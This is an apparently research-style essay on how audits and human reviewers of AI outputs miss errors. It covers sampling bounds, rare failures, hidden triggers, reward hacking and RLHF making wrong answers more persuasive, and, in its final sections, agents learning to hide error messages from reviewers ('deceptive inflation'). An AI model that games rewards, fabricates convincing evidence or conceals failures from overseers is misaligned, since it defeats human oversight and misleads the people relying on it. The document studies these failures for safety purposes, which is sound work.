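If reviewers catch 30% of errors, 3,000 checks that find no errors show, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about 0.33%. With the same reviewers, a developer who wants a 95% chance of catching at least one error when the true error rate is 0.1% needs about 10,000 checks. About 3,000 would be enough if reviewers caught every error.

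These corrections work only if someone knows the sensitivity. Otherwise, 3,000 clean checks limit only the product $ps$ to 0.1%. The error rate could be 0.1% with reviewers who notice every error, or 10% with reviewers who notice one in a hundred. Developers therefore have to measure sensitivity separately, for instance by mixing known errors into the sample. Kaur similarly recommends running safety tests on a model known to have the dangerous ability and reporting how often the tests detect it. According to Kaur, laboratories often build such models but almost never report that figure.

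If the sensitivity is zero, $ps$ is zero, and a sample of any size has no chance of catching anything. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* makes the same distinction for automatic detectors of catastrophic behaviour. A detector with a small chance of recognising a catastrophic action can still reveal that a model is dangerous, given a good enough estimate of how often it would raise the alarm. But if the detector has no chance of recognising some catastrophic actions, a model that has learned which ones can take them and still appear harmless.

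An average sensitivity doesn't show whether reviewers miss some kinds of error entirely. Reviewers who recognise 30% of errors may notice every kind 30% of the time, or they may always notice three kinds in ten and never notice the other seven. In the second case, dividing the observed error rate by 0.3 still gives a fair estimate of the overall rate, as long as the mix of errors stays the same. But these reviewers will never find an example of the other seven kinds, however many randomly chosen outputs they check.

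False alarms are easier to handle than misses. Meletis and colleagues explain that surveillance programmes usually assume there are no false alarms, because officials investigate every positive result until they confirm it or rule it out. Auditors can likewise check each flagged output again. Approved outputs don't normally get a second check, so any faults the reviewer missed stay undetected.

### Following a single wrong output

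For one wrong output, sensitivity as used so far combines two things: whether the error leaves any sign in the material the reviewer sees, and whether the reviewer recognises that sign. Separating them gives a chain of three factors:

$$P(\text{caught}) = \text{coverage} \times \text{observability} \times \text{sensitivity}$$

Observability is the share of errors that leave a visible sign. Sensitivity in this formula has to be measured only on visible errors, because sensitivity measured on all errors already includes observability, which the formula would then count twice.

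In an example with invented numbers, there are 1,000 wrong outputs, and coverage is 1%, observability 60% and sensitivity 50%. Reviewers check ten of the wrong outputs. Six of those contain a visible sign of the error, and the reviewers recognise three. Of the 997 errors that are missed, 990 are in outputs nobody checked, four have no visible sign, and three have a sign that the reviewers overlook. Each wrong output therefore has a 0.3% chance of being caught.

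Perfect reviewers would double the share of errors caught from 0.3% to 0.6%. Checking every output would raise it to 30%, but would take a hundred times as many checks and still miss 70% of the errors. Coverage has the largest effect when audits are sparse, but observability and sensitivity limit the share of errors caught even at full coverage.

Multiplying the three averages gives the right answer only if the factors are unrelated. Random selection ensures that coverage doesn't depend on the kind of error, but letting labellers skip subjects they lack the expertise for, as InstructGPT's were instructed to do, doesn't ensure this. Suppose half of all errors concern easy subjects and half concern hard ones. Reviewers check 2% of the easy outputs and recognise 90% of the errors there. They skip the hard outputs, where they would recognise 10%. If every error is visible, average coverage is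 1% and average sensitivity is 50%, which multiply to 0.5%. The audit actually catches 0.9% of all errors, and all of those are on easy subjects.

Workload also links the factors. If a team doubles its coverage by halving the time it spends on each output, and its sensitivity falls from 50% to 25% as a result, it catches no more errors than before. Training can link them too, because a policy rewarded for reviewers' approval may learn to make errors that are harder to see.

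### Errors that appear only under rare conditions

Unusual situations are about as rare in a random sample as they are in use. Suppose a policy always fails under a condition that occurs in one in 100,000 prompts. These failures add 0.001% to its overall error rate, and 3,000 random checks have a 3% chance of including one. Reaching a 95% chance would take about 300,000 checks, which would cost $6 million at $20 each, even if reviewers made no mistakes.

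The rare condition can also be chance, because a language model doesn't always answer the same question in the same way. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small models trained for safety. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most predictable answer to each request, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each, it responded harmfully at least once to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

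An automatic judge decided which answers were harmful. With so many answers, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of the requests. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that false alarms were much rarer than that, so they probably don't explain most of the increase for Llama-3.1-8B.

Small changes in wording also greatly changed the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4 had less than a one-in-a-million chance of answering one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes harmfully. For the worst of 25 rewordings with much the same meaning, the chance was 19%. An audit that included only the original wording would almost always have missed this risk. Even a one-in-a-million failure would happen about once a day in a model that receives a million queries a day.

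Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate such small probabilities without collecting huge samples. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from this altered version, and weighted each answer by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. For example, if the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to give a harmful answer, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of an answer. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method needs access to the model's weights, and it still relies on a judge that can recognise the harm.

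Some failures may be too rare to find even this way. The Alignment Research Center considers cases in which billions of samples might not contain a single catastrophic one, and proposes estimating the risk from the structure of the network instead. In its early experiments, this approach had not yet outperformed importance sampling. The Center also points out that a model is usually in use for far longer than it is in training. A failure with a probability of one in ten million per output has about a 10% chance of appearing among a million training outputs, but it will almost certainly appear among 100 million outputs after release.

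### When finding a hidden behaviour becomes exponentially hard

*Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, June 2026) is a theoretical study of how many checks an auditor needs when many different policies earn almost the same reward. In its model, the auditor knows that the policy is one of $M$ near-optimal candidates, and can pick any situation and see exactly what the policy would do there. The auditor must work out how the policy behaves overall, which is more than estimating its average error rate.

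Their main result applies when the candidates differ meaningfully in behaviour but each situation reveals very little. In any one situation, at most $b$ candidates depart from a common default response. After $n$ questions that all produce the default, the auditor has ruled out at most $nb$ candidates and has to guess among the rest. The probability of identifying the right one is therefore at most

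$$\frac{nb+1}{M}$$

In one example, an environment has $M$ branches, each candidate does something unusual on only one branch, and all candidates earn the same reward. With 1,024 branches, an auditor needs 921 questions for a 90% chance of success. The number of questions grows only linearly with the number of candidates, but exponentially with the number of bits needed to tell them apart. Telling 1,024 candidates apart takes ten bits, and each further bit doubles the number of candidates and roughly doubles the number of questions.

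Auditing can be easy even when there are many candidates. An 8-by-8 grid has 3,432 equally good shortest routes between opposite corners, but an auditor can identify the policy's route with 14 questions by asking for its next move at each step. The first answer rules out half of the routes. In the branching environment, nearly every answer rules out only one candidate.

The hard case is closely related to the rule of three. Each branch comes up in one episode out of 1,024, so an auditor who watched random episodes would need about 2,360 of them for a 90% chance of seeing the unusual branch. An auditor who chose the situations would need 921, which is a worthwhile saving but still a large number to check.

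The auditor needs even more checks if they see only samples of the policy's behaviour and the unusual behaviour is slight. Suppose a policy normally chooses an action 50% of the time, but chooses it 52% of the time in one of 1,024 situations. Shihab and colleagues estimate that detecting this takes around 2.6 million samples, ignoring constant factors. Doubling the difference to four percentage points would cut the number to a quarter.

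As a remedy, they also propose penalising a policy during training for behaving differently from a trusted reference policy. On a 6-by-6 grid with 252 equally short routes, increasing this penalty reduced the acceptable routes to 16, then two, then one. The remedy requires a reference policy that performs as well as possible and has already been audited, which developers often lack.

The branching environment is deliberately hard, and Shihab and colleagues don't claim that real environments resemble it. A language model with a hidden trigger, such as a phrase that makes it write insecure code, would come close to it. Errors that show up across many kinds of prompt would be more like the grid.

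### When the policy changes after the audit

A bound from an audit applies only to the audited policy and the pool of prompts sampled. Meletis and colleagues note that officials in veterinary surveillance have to specify in advance what counts as a case, the population, the period, and the level of infection they want to detect. An audit of a model needs the same details, and the period is the hardest requirement to meet during training because the policy changes at every step.

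Suppose reviewers spread 102 audits evenly over the 40 steps of the small training run. If they found no errors, they could bound the average error rate over the run at 2.9%. Now suppose the policy makes no errors for 36 steps, then starts exploiting the reward and gets 20% of its outputs wrong in the last four. Only about ten audits fall in those four steps, and there is an 11% chance that all ten outputs are correct. The average error rate over the run is 2%, which is within the bound, but the developer would release a policy that gets a fifth of its outputs wrong. To bound the final policy's error rate at 0.1%, reviewers would have to check 3,000 of that policy's outputs and find no errors.

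The penalty for drifting away from the starting model provides limited protection. If an audited policy has an error rate of 0.1% and further training moves it by a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 1, the error rate could in principle reach about 22% in the worst case, where all the movement makes wrong outputs more likely. Reward hacking pushes the policy towards this case because it favours wrong outputs that score well.

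A change in the prompts can invalidate a bound even if the policy stays the same. Kaur points out that zero failures on one set of prompts put no limit on the failure rate for another set, unless there is reason to think the two are alike. When Kaur compared two widely used safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, though, so the benchmarks may still resemble real attacks.

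### When an average is good enough

An error rate of 0.1% may be excellent for a writing assistant but intolerable for a system that controls a power station. Christiano, whose 2017 experiments introduced sparse human feedback, distinguished in 2021 between low-stakes and high-stakes settings. A setting is low-stakes if no small number of decisions can do much damage, so only the system's average behaviour over a long time matters.

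Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, restate his formal version. Let $\rho$ be the most that a single decision can cost, and $k$ the number of decisions the system makes before developers can retrain it on new data. The product $\rho k$ is roughly the damage the system can do before anyone corrects it, and the stakes are low if this is small compared with the total value at stake. With a perfect training objective, it should then be possible to keep the total loss over $T$ decisions, compared with a system that always does what people want, within the order of

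$$\rho k \sqrt{T}$$

Quadrupling the number of decisions only doubles this bound, so the bound on the average loss per decision halves. Mathematicians have proved bounds of this kind for simpler learning problems. Christiano argues that something similar should hold for neural networks, but there is no proof.

Retraining therefore removes much of the problem of changing policies and prompts. The policy may do badly on unfamiliar prompts for a while, but people label some of the new outputs and the next round of training corrects it, so nobody has to foresee the difficult cases.

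Random audits can supply these corrections. Suppose a coding assistant keeps making a mistake that costs $10 to repair, and the chance of catching each occurrence is 0.3%, as in the illustration above. On average it makes the mistake about 333 times, at a cost of $3,330, before an audit catches it. If retraining needs 50 examples, the cost rises to about $167,000, plus the cost of any mistakes made during retraining. That cost may be acceptable for a product with millions of users.

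If the same mistake could cause a disaster, these audits would be almost useless. They would have a 99.7% chance of missing the first occurrence, and catching it afterwards would not undo it. The essay *learning with catastrophes* defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people are unwilling to let it happen even once, such as a self-driving car speeding through a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. Retraining needs examples of failure, and here even one is unacceptable. Such a setting needs checks on every dangerous action before it takes effect, or limits on what the system can do.

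Some errors can do harm even when the stakes are low. The bound assumes a perfect training objective, which audits don't provide if reviewers never recognise a certain kind of error. Retraining would then leave the error in place or even reinforce it, and small losses could add up indefinitely. Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes in human judgement to average out over training, so they worry mainly about systematic ones.

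Buhl and colleagues apply the distinction to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. To keep the stakes low, the agent works in a data centre with no outside connection for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and returns something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. Two AI models debate whether the agent's actions are right, and the developers retrain the agent on the results. This scheme evaluates every action, so it is far from a sparse audit. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody can yet make a strong safety argument along these lines. In a high-stakes setting, their claim that retraining keeps the error rate from drifting would also fail, because a few errors could do great harm before the next update.

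Even in the low-stakes case, a version of the model trained as a checker debates the final paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every round. The extra rounds help to the extent that the mistakes differ between rounds, because a flaw that no round can detect passes all of them.

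## How often human reviewers miss errors

Researchers can measure a reviewer's sensitivity, the share of errors the reviewer catches, only on outputs they already know to be wrong. Most studies of human feedback lack such outputs, so they report how often labellers agree, although labellers who agree can all be wrong.

### Why agreement doesn't show accuracy

The labellers who ranked outputs for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, found almost the same rate, 72%, among people comparing summaries of online posts. Suppose two labellers each pick the better output with probability $a$ and make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

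$$a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

An agreement rate of 73% then implies an accuracy of 84%. But suppose that in a fifth of the pairs, the worse output contains something that fools everyone, such as an invented statistic. The labellers all choose wrongly on those pairs, so they agree perfectly. If they are independently right 78.5% of the time on the other pairs, they still agree on 73% of all pairs, but their overall accuracy is only 63%.

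On one subset of the comparisons in Stiennon and colleagues' study, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. When the researchers discussed the comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%. Discussion can correct careless mistakes, but it can also spread one person's mistake to the others. The researchers also trained the labellers to match their choices and kept those who did so often enough. The labellers could therefore have learned the researchers' blind spots, which would have raised the agreement rate.

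Taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. It would have risen to about 81% if the labellers had made independent mistakes and the researchers had always been right. The agreement rates don't show whether the gain was smaller because the labellers shared some mistakes or because the researchers, who often disagreed with one another, were an unreliable standard.

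Ouyang and colleagues had a second group of labellers who produced no training data and took no screening test. These labellers agreed with one another 77% of the time, more often than the screened team did. Screening probably did not make the labels worse, despite this difference.

Repeated labels help correct careless slips, which happen even on easy material. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of questions that people find easy, had four people independently answer each of 136 questions, typically in about a minute. Individual answers were right 90.8% of the time, and a reviewer attributed all 50 mistakes to the people rather than to unclear questions. A majority vote would have corrected every slip, but only because the test kept only questions that at least three of the four people answered correctly. This filter excluded any question that misled most people. Accuracy was 80.3% on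 the larger set of questions before filtering.

### An experiment with known right answers

Wen and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning makes a model's errors harder for people to notice by comparing human reviews of outputs from before and after this training. They had a correct answer for every output, so they could directly count the errors reviewers missed.

The experiment had two tasks. In the reading task, a model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Three to five people working without a time limit had established the correct answer, and the other option was the wrong answer that had received the most votes. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program to solve a given problem.

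For the reading task, the researchers hired 45 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. After a trial, they removed people who were often wrong, especially those who simply agreed with the model, and kept 35. For the programming task, they kept 10 of 20 students after removing some for cheating or carelessness. Readers had 3 minutes per answer and could consult the passage. Programmers had 10 minutes and could run the program on test cases they wrote themselves.

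Readers earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. Programmers earned $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence and $1 for a wrong one given with full confidence. None of them knew which version of the model had produced an output, and none judged the same question twice.

The researchers trained the reading model separately with two reward models. One was built from people's judgements of answers and arguments for the same task, and the other was a general reward model built from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from different AI models. The programming model's reward came from the two simplest tests for each problem. The table shows how reviewers did before and after training.

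| Setting | Change in approval rate | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Miss rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved in any of these settings, yet a developer who looked only at human approval would have thought the programming model had improved by 14 points. In the first setting, reviewers ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

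The miss rate counts approvals of wrong outputs but leaves out the other kind of wrong verdict, rejections of correct outputs. Wen and colleagues calculated it on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, roughly 100 per setting, so a change in the mix of questions can't explain the increase. The two starting rates for the reading task, 41.0% and 46.7%, are for the same untrained model on somewhat different questions. Differences of five or six points may therefore be due to chance, but the increases were 18 to 24 points.

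Nine of the ten programmers made more mistakes after the model's training, as did more than 70% of the readers in both settings, so the increase wasn't due to a few gullible people. It wasn't due to less effort either. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after the training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

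The programmers caught 52% of wrong programs, down from 70%. At that lower rate, an audit by the same people would need about a third more checks to support the same upper bound on the error rate.

### How the wrong answers became convincing

Before the training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often easy to reject. Some contained irrelevant or nonsensical evidence, and others started by defending one option and ended by supporting the other. After the training, the arguments were more consistent, with subtler logical mistakes. The model still invented evidence, but more persuasively. For a question about the funding of open-access journals, it made up economic statistics, and a reviewer cited them as a reason for agreeing. In other cases it quoted real fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer, so a reviewer who checked the quotation would find it in the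 passage.

Wrong programs changed in a similar way. Before the training, they typically failed the first test a reviewer wrote, but afterwards some passed all three to five of the reviewer's tests. One reviewer was completely certain that a program was correct after it passed four tests, but the program passed only 26.8% of the full test set.

The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more complicated branching. Reviewers who couldn't follow the logic relied on their tests, which these programs often passed. The programs also contained fewer of the faults reviewers look for first, such as a line that reads past the end of a list.

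A wrong program earns the reward if it passes the two simplest tests, so training makes such programs more common, even if the model does not intend to deceive. People who write similar tests then approve these programs too.

Wen and colleagues tested this explanation by rewarding models for true correctness. These models gave more correct answers, and reviewers' miss rates rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the main cause was the imperfect rewards rather than reinforcement learning itself.

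### How much weight the experiment can bear

The models were small even for 2024, with 7 billion parameters each, and current models make far fewer mistakes on tasks like these. But reviewers might still miss as large a share of the mistakes, because a better model avoids many obvious errors and those that remain could be harder to see.

The time limits are a bigger problem, especially for the reading task. A 5,000-token passage has perhaps 3,800 words and takes about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so a reviewer could read about a fifth of it in the three minutes allowed. Many of the misses may therefore have happened because reviewers didn't have time to read the whole passage. Wen and colleagues reply that ordinary crowdsourced feedback often takes only about a minute. The results are therefore more relevant to quick labelling than to audits, which are supposed to be more careful.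 The 10-minute limit for programs was less restrictive, and reviewers missed fewer errors in them.

The programming experiment also used no human judgements during training. The two-test reward imitated the way reviewers check programs, so a program that exploited it was likely to fool reviewers too. The experiment is direct evidence about training on weak tests, but only indirect evidence about training on human approval.

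In late 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raised a more serious challenge in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the study's code and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking. When they fixed these problems in one experiment and reran it, they found no evidence for the original claims. They describe their evidence as "not comprehensive" because they repeated only one setting.

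The criticism is about how the models were trained, not whether people misjudged the outputs. Reviewers approved between 30% and 47% of the wrong outputs even before the disputed training, and they approved more afterwards. The experiment still shows that an output can become more convincing without becoming more correct, and that paid, screened reviewers can fail to notice. It doesn't show whether the usual training, done well, has this effect, or how large the effect would be.

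### Experienced programmers with 50 minutes

Even reviewers with more time and experience missed many bugs in a study at OpenAI. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, drew their reviewers from the contractors who labelled data for ChatGPT. These contractors reported a median of five years' Python experience. They could run the code and consult manuals, and typically took about 50 minutes per review, five times the limit for Wen and colleagues' students.

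The researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug, so that the locations of the errors were known. The contractors also checked that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers then compared how often other contractors, ChatGPT, and CriticGPT identified the inserted bugs in their reviews. CriticGPT is a model from the GPT-4 family that the researchers had trained with human feedback to point out faults.

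Both models caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did, even though the selection favoured bugs that an AI critic sometimes missed. McAleese and colleagues say the most important reason was that contractors working alone made fewer comments. The other main reasons they give are that contractors sometimes didn't know a particular programming library and that some bugs were hard to find. More time would help least with missing knowledge, since a reviewer who doesn't know how a library behaves may see no reason to look it up.

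The result ranks people and models on inserted bugs, but it doesn't give the rate at which people miss ordinary ones. Inserted bugs were harder to find and, on average, more severe than the bugs labellers had previously caught in ChatGPT's answers. The previously caught bugs are more natural because they came from the model itself, but they exclude any that labellers overlooked, so researchers can't use them to estimate a miss rate.

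### A second look at "flawless" answers

McAleese and colleagues also looked for errors that labellers had already missed. They had CriticGPT critique a large set of ChatGPT training answers, mostly unrelated to code, that one contractor had rated "flawless". Where the critique raised a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer using the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor judged that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate test without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

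It is tempting to conclude that the critic made reviewers four times as good at finding errors, but the two percentages describe different groups of answers. The 24% applies only to answers in which the critic had raised a problem, while the 6% applies to "flawless" answers in general. The share of all answers that the assisted reviewers downgraded is therefore

$$0.24 \times \text{share of answers in which the critic raised a problem}$$

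If the critic raised a problem in half of 10,000 answers, assisted reviewers would downgrade 1,200, twice the 600 that unassisted reviewers would downgrade. If it raised a problem in only a quarter, both groups would downgrade 600, but the critic would still save work because reviewers would have to read only 2,500 answers to find as many problems.

Reviewers who read a confident critique may also have lowered their ratings even when the fault it described was trivial or imaginary. The unassisted reviewers probably missed some of the same errors as the first contractor, so 6% likely understates how many "flawless" answers had serious problems. If these reviewers caught half of the problems and raised no false alarms, the true figure would be 12%.

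A fair comparison would randomly assign reviewers to assess the same answers with or without critiques, include answers in which the critic found nothing, and settle disagreements with a more thorough check. The existing figures show that serious problems remain in the training data after one paid labeller has approved it, but they don't show how many.

### What AI help adds, and what it invents

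One possible remedy is to give reviewers an AI critic. McAleese and colleagues tested this on bugs that labellers had caught earlier. Contractors who used CriticGPT wrote substantially more complete reviews than contractors working alone, and other contractors preferred the assisted reviews 60% of the time.

But the critic also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems far more often than people did. Contractors removed some of these comments, so the assisted reviews contained fewer false claims than the critic's own. They added comments less often than they removed them, and their reviews were no more complete than the critic's. People mostly contributed by rejecting bad suggestions, so if the critic missed an error, the assisted reviewer would probably miss it too.

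A critic that lists more problems is likely to find more real bugs, but also to report more that don't exist. McAleese and colleagues could adjust how many problems the critic listed, but didn't know which setting would produce the best training data.

False complaints matter most when errors are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a critic points out the fault in 40 of the wrong answers but also invents a fault in a fifth of the 950 correct ones. A reviewer who accepts every complaint rejects 230 answers, 190 of them correct. If the reviewer recognises nine in ten of the false complaints, only 19 correct answers are rejected, but at five minutes each, checking the false complaints alone takes almost 16 hours.

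People make mistakes when they check an AI's judgement. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) studied this in *EduPanel*, using an AI judge that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 videos alone, then saw the AI's scores and explanations and could revise their own scores. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points, but warned the participants only that the AI could be wrong.

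The teachers also rated how far they agreed with each of the AI's scores. Across 26 planted errors and 80 sound scores, a randomly chosen error got a lower rating than a randomly chosen sound score about 77% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. The ratings were useful but far from reliable, even though the researchers had left out errors that a viewer couldn't verify from the video. With the AI's unaltered scores, the teachers' own average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. However, the reference scores were partly based on the AI's comments, which probably makes the AI's help look better than it was. The study is also small, and judging a teaching video is more subjective than judging whether a program works.

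AI help can also fail because a problem is too hard for the critic. McAleese and colleagues showed contractors two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one correct and one wrong, and gave them 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running the code. Their accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder, and an early version of the critic gave no significant help. The researchers had generated many solutions to find pairs that were hard to tell apart, but they used only one critique per solution, and the critic couldn't spot the remaining bugs. Both critics and the models they check have improved greatly since then.

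Newer systems try to filter out invented errors before a person sees them. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie and Ye, 2026) describes a method in which one part searches a solution for errors, both as a whole and in pieces, and another checks whether each suspected error is real and serious. The method aims to discard wrong solutions while keeping almost all the correct ones. On competition and research problems, it cut the number of wrong solutions that experts had to review by an average of 46% compared with voting methods. It also found errors in published papers, and the papers' authors confirmed them.

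Having an AI critic filter out solutions with serious faults saves experts a lot of time, but it doesn't make them better at recognising the errors that are left. Those errors are probably harder to spot than average, because the AI found no serious fault in the solutions that contain them. An expert who catches 70% of errors in unfiltered solutions may catch a smaller share in filtered ones. Reviewers who all rely on the same critic also share its blind spots, which may raise their agreement rate.

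### When the expert's answer is wrong

So far, we have treated someone else's answer as correct. On advanced problems, that answer often comes from an expert, and AI models are now good enough to find mistakes in it. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each with a solution from a specialist in the field. A typical problem would take a leading expert about a day or less.

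The researchers at first marked several answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as wrong. When they consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. In each case, the model's answer matched the corrected solution. Astra's final score was 49 out of 50. The specialists had chosen the problems themselves and had no tight deadline, so haste and lack of expertise don't explain their mistakes.

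*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a larger audit, found the same problem in existing physics tests. Faculty members and graduate researchers examined six collections of questions used to evaluate AI models. They attributed 194 of the models' 308 apparent errors to the test materials, 95 to the automatic grading and only 19 to the models. Faults in the materials included wrong reference answers, ambiguous questions and missing assumptions.

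For four of the six collections, the experts examined only questions on which every attempt by the model GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong, so these totals don't give the share of all questions with faults. CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 specialist-written questions on the theory of solids and liquids, gives a better estimate because the experts checked every question. They found faults in 30, repaired 29 and dropped one. GPT-5.6-Sol's average score then rose from 61% to 87%. The experts could also make mistakes, and since they saw the models' answers, a persuasive wrong answer might have swayed some of them.

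When a model is more reliable than the person checking it, most of their disagreements come from the person's errors. Suppose a model is wrong on 2% of problems and an expert on 5%, independently, and they never make the same mistake. Only the expert is wrong on 4.9% of problems, only the model is wrong on 1.9%, and both are wrong in different ways on 0.1%. If the expert's answer is treated as correct, about 71% of the model's apparent errors are correct answers. Training on the expert's verdicts would penalise the model for those correct answers.

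A second check of each disagreement can correct many of these verdicts, as it did for Chandra and colleagues. It misses cases where the model and the expert give the same wrong answer, because only disagreements are rechecked. To find those errors, someone would have to recheck a sample of the answers both accepted, using a method that doesn't repeat the expert's mistake.

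## Errors that leave no trace in what reviewers see

A second check can correct a reviewer's mistake only if the material under review contains some sign of the error. Suppose an AI agent has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. The driver installs properly, but CUDA fails to install. The agent had set its command to discard error messages, so the log records only the successful driver installation. A reviewer who sees only this log can't find the failure, however carefully they read.

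Reviewers miss these errors because of low observability (the share of errors that leave a visible sign), not because of low sensitivity. If 200 CUDA installations fail and the agent hides the error message in 150 of them, observability is 25%. A reviewer who reads all 200 logs and never overlooks an error message has perfect sensitivity but catches only 50 failures. More time, better pay or a second opinion won't help catch the rest. Showing the reviewer the agent's commands would, provided the reviewer understands the instruction that hides the error message.

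In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) describe a 2017 case in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball, and sometimes rewarded it when it was only in front of the ball. Chatbot users are in a similar position when they rate an answer without seeing the web pages it draws on.

### Why training can favour a silent log

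The installation example comes from *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024), a mathematical study of feedback from people who see only part of what happened. In its model, the reviewer considers every explanation that fits the log, weighs each by how likely it seems, and judges the run by the average value. If the log records only the driver installation, either the agent stopped there or it tried to install CUDA and hid the failure. The table shows the values for a reviewer who finds these two explanations equally likely.

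| What happened | What the log records | True value | Reviewer's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | Driver and CUDA installed | 11 | 11 |
| Agent stopped after the driver | Driver installed | 1 | −2 |
| CUDA failed, error visible | Driver installed, CUDA error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | Driver installed | −5 | −2 |

The hidden failure is the worst outcome, but the reviewer rates its log above the one with the error message. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a rating difference of 2 means the reviewer picks the hidden failure's log in about 88% of comparisons.

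Now suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. An agent that leaves error messages on earns 3.5 on average, which the reviewer estimates correctly. An agent that hides them earns 3, but the reviewer estimates 4.5. When Lang and colleagues simulated training with these values, the policy learned to hide errors.

A more suspicious reviewer could prevent this. If $s$ is the probability the reviewer gives to a hidden failure on seeing the silent log, and $r$ is the extra penalty for hiding one (1 in the table), training favours hiding errors whenever

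$$s < \frac{5}{5+r}$$

With $r = 1$, hiding is advantageous until the reviewer is more than 83% sure that a silent log conceals a failure. If the reviewer objected to hiding much more strongly, with $r = 45$, a suspicion of just over 10% would be enough to remove the advantage.

But a suspicious reviewer also penalises honest agents. Suppose CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing, so the best decision is to stop after the driver and earn 1. A reviewer who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure values the resulting log at −4.4, which is worse than the −2.5 that an attempt with visible errors earns on average. Training therefore favours an attempt that will probably fail, because the agent gains more from avoiding suspicion than it loses from the failure.

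### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation. Compared with the truly best policy, the trained policy makes reviewers overestimate its results more, which earns it a higher apparent reward. The definition doesn't require intent by the model. They call the second failure overjustification, in which the policy reduces reviewers' underestimation of its work but gets worse results because of it. Their example is a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work was done, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

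They prove that if training on partial views leads away from the best policy, it must produce at least one of these failures. The reason takes only a few steps. Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's true average value and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ the average value that reviewers infer from what they see. The difference between them is the average overestimate minus the average underestimate:

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar{E}^{+}(\pi) - \bar{E}^{-}(\pi)$$

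Training on the reviewers' choices maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$. If it produces the wrong policy, that policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the best policy, so $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ is larger. The wrong policy must therefore have a larger overestimate or a smaller underestimate than the best one.

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, so collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't help. It also assumes that the same run always produces the same log, and that reviewers choose consistently according to their beliefs. Real reviewers are less consistent, and Lang and colleagues expect the problems to be at least as bad in practice. But the theorem doesn't show how large the loss is or how often it occurs in commercial training.

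The result depends on the reviewer not knowing the policy. Someone who knew exactly how often this agent hides errors, and how often CUDA fails, would estimate its average performance correctly even without reading a log. An audit could reveal some of this, but how suspicious a reviewer should be changes whenever training changes the agent's behaviour.

### When feedback cannot reveal the true reward

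The labels may not contain enough information even for a developer who knows the reviewer's beliefs and takes them into account. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the developer can learn only the average value of the two cases from the reviewer's choices.

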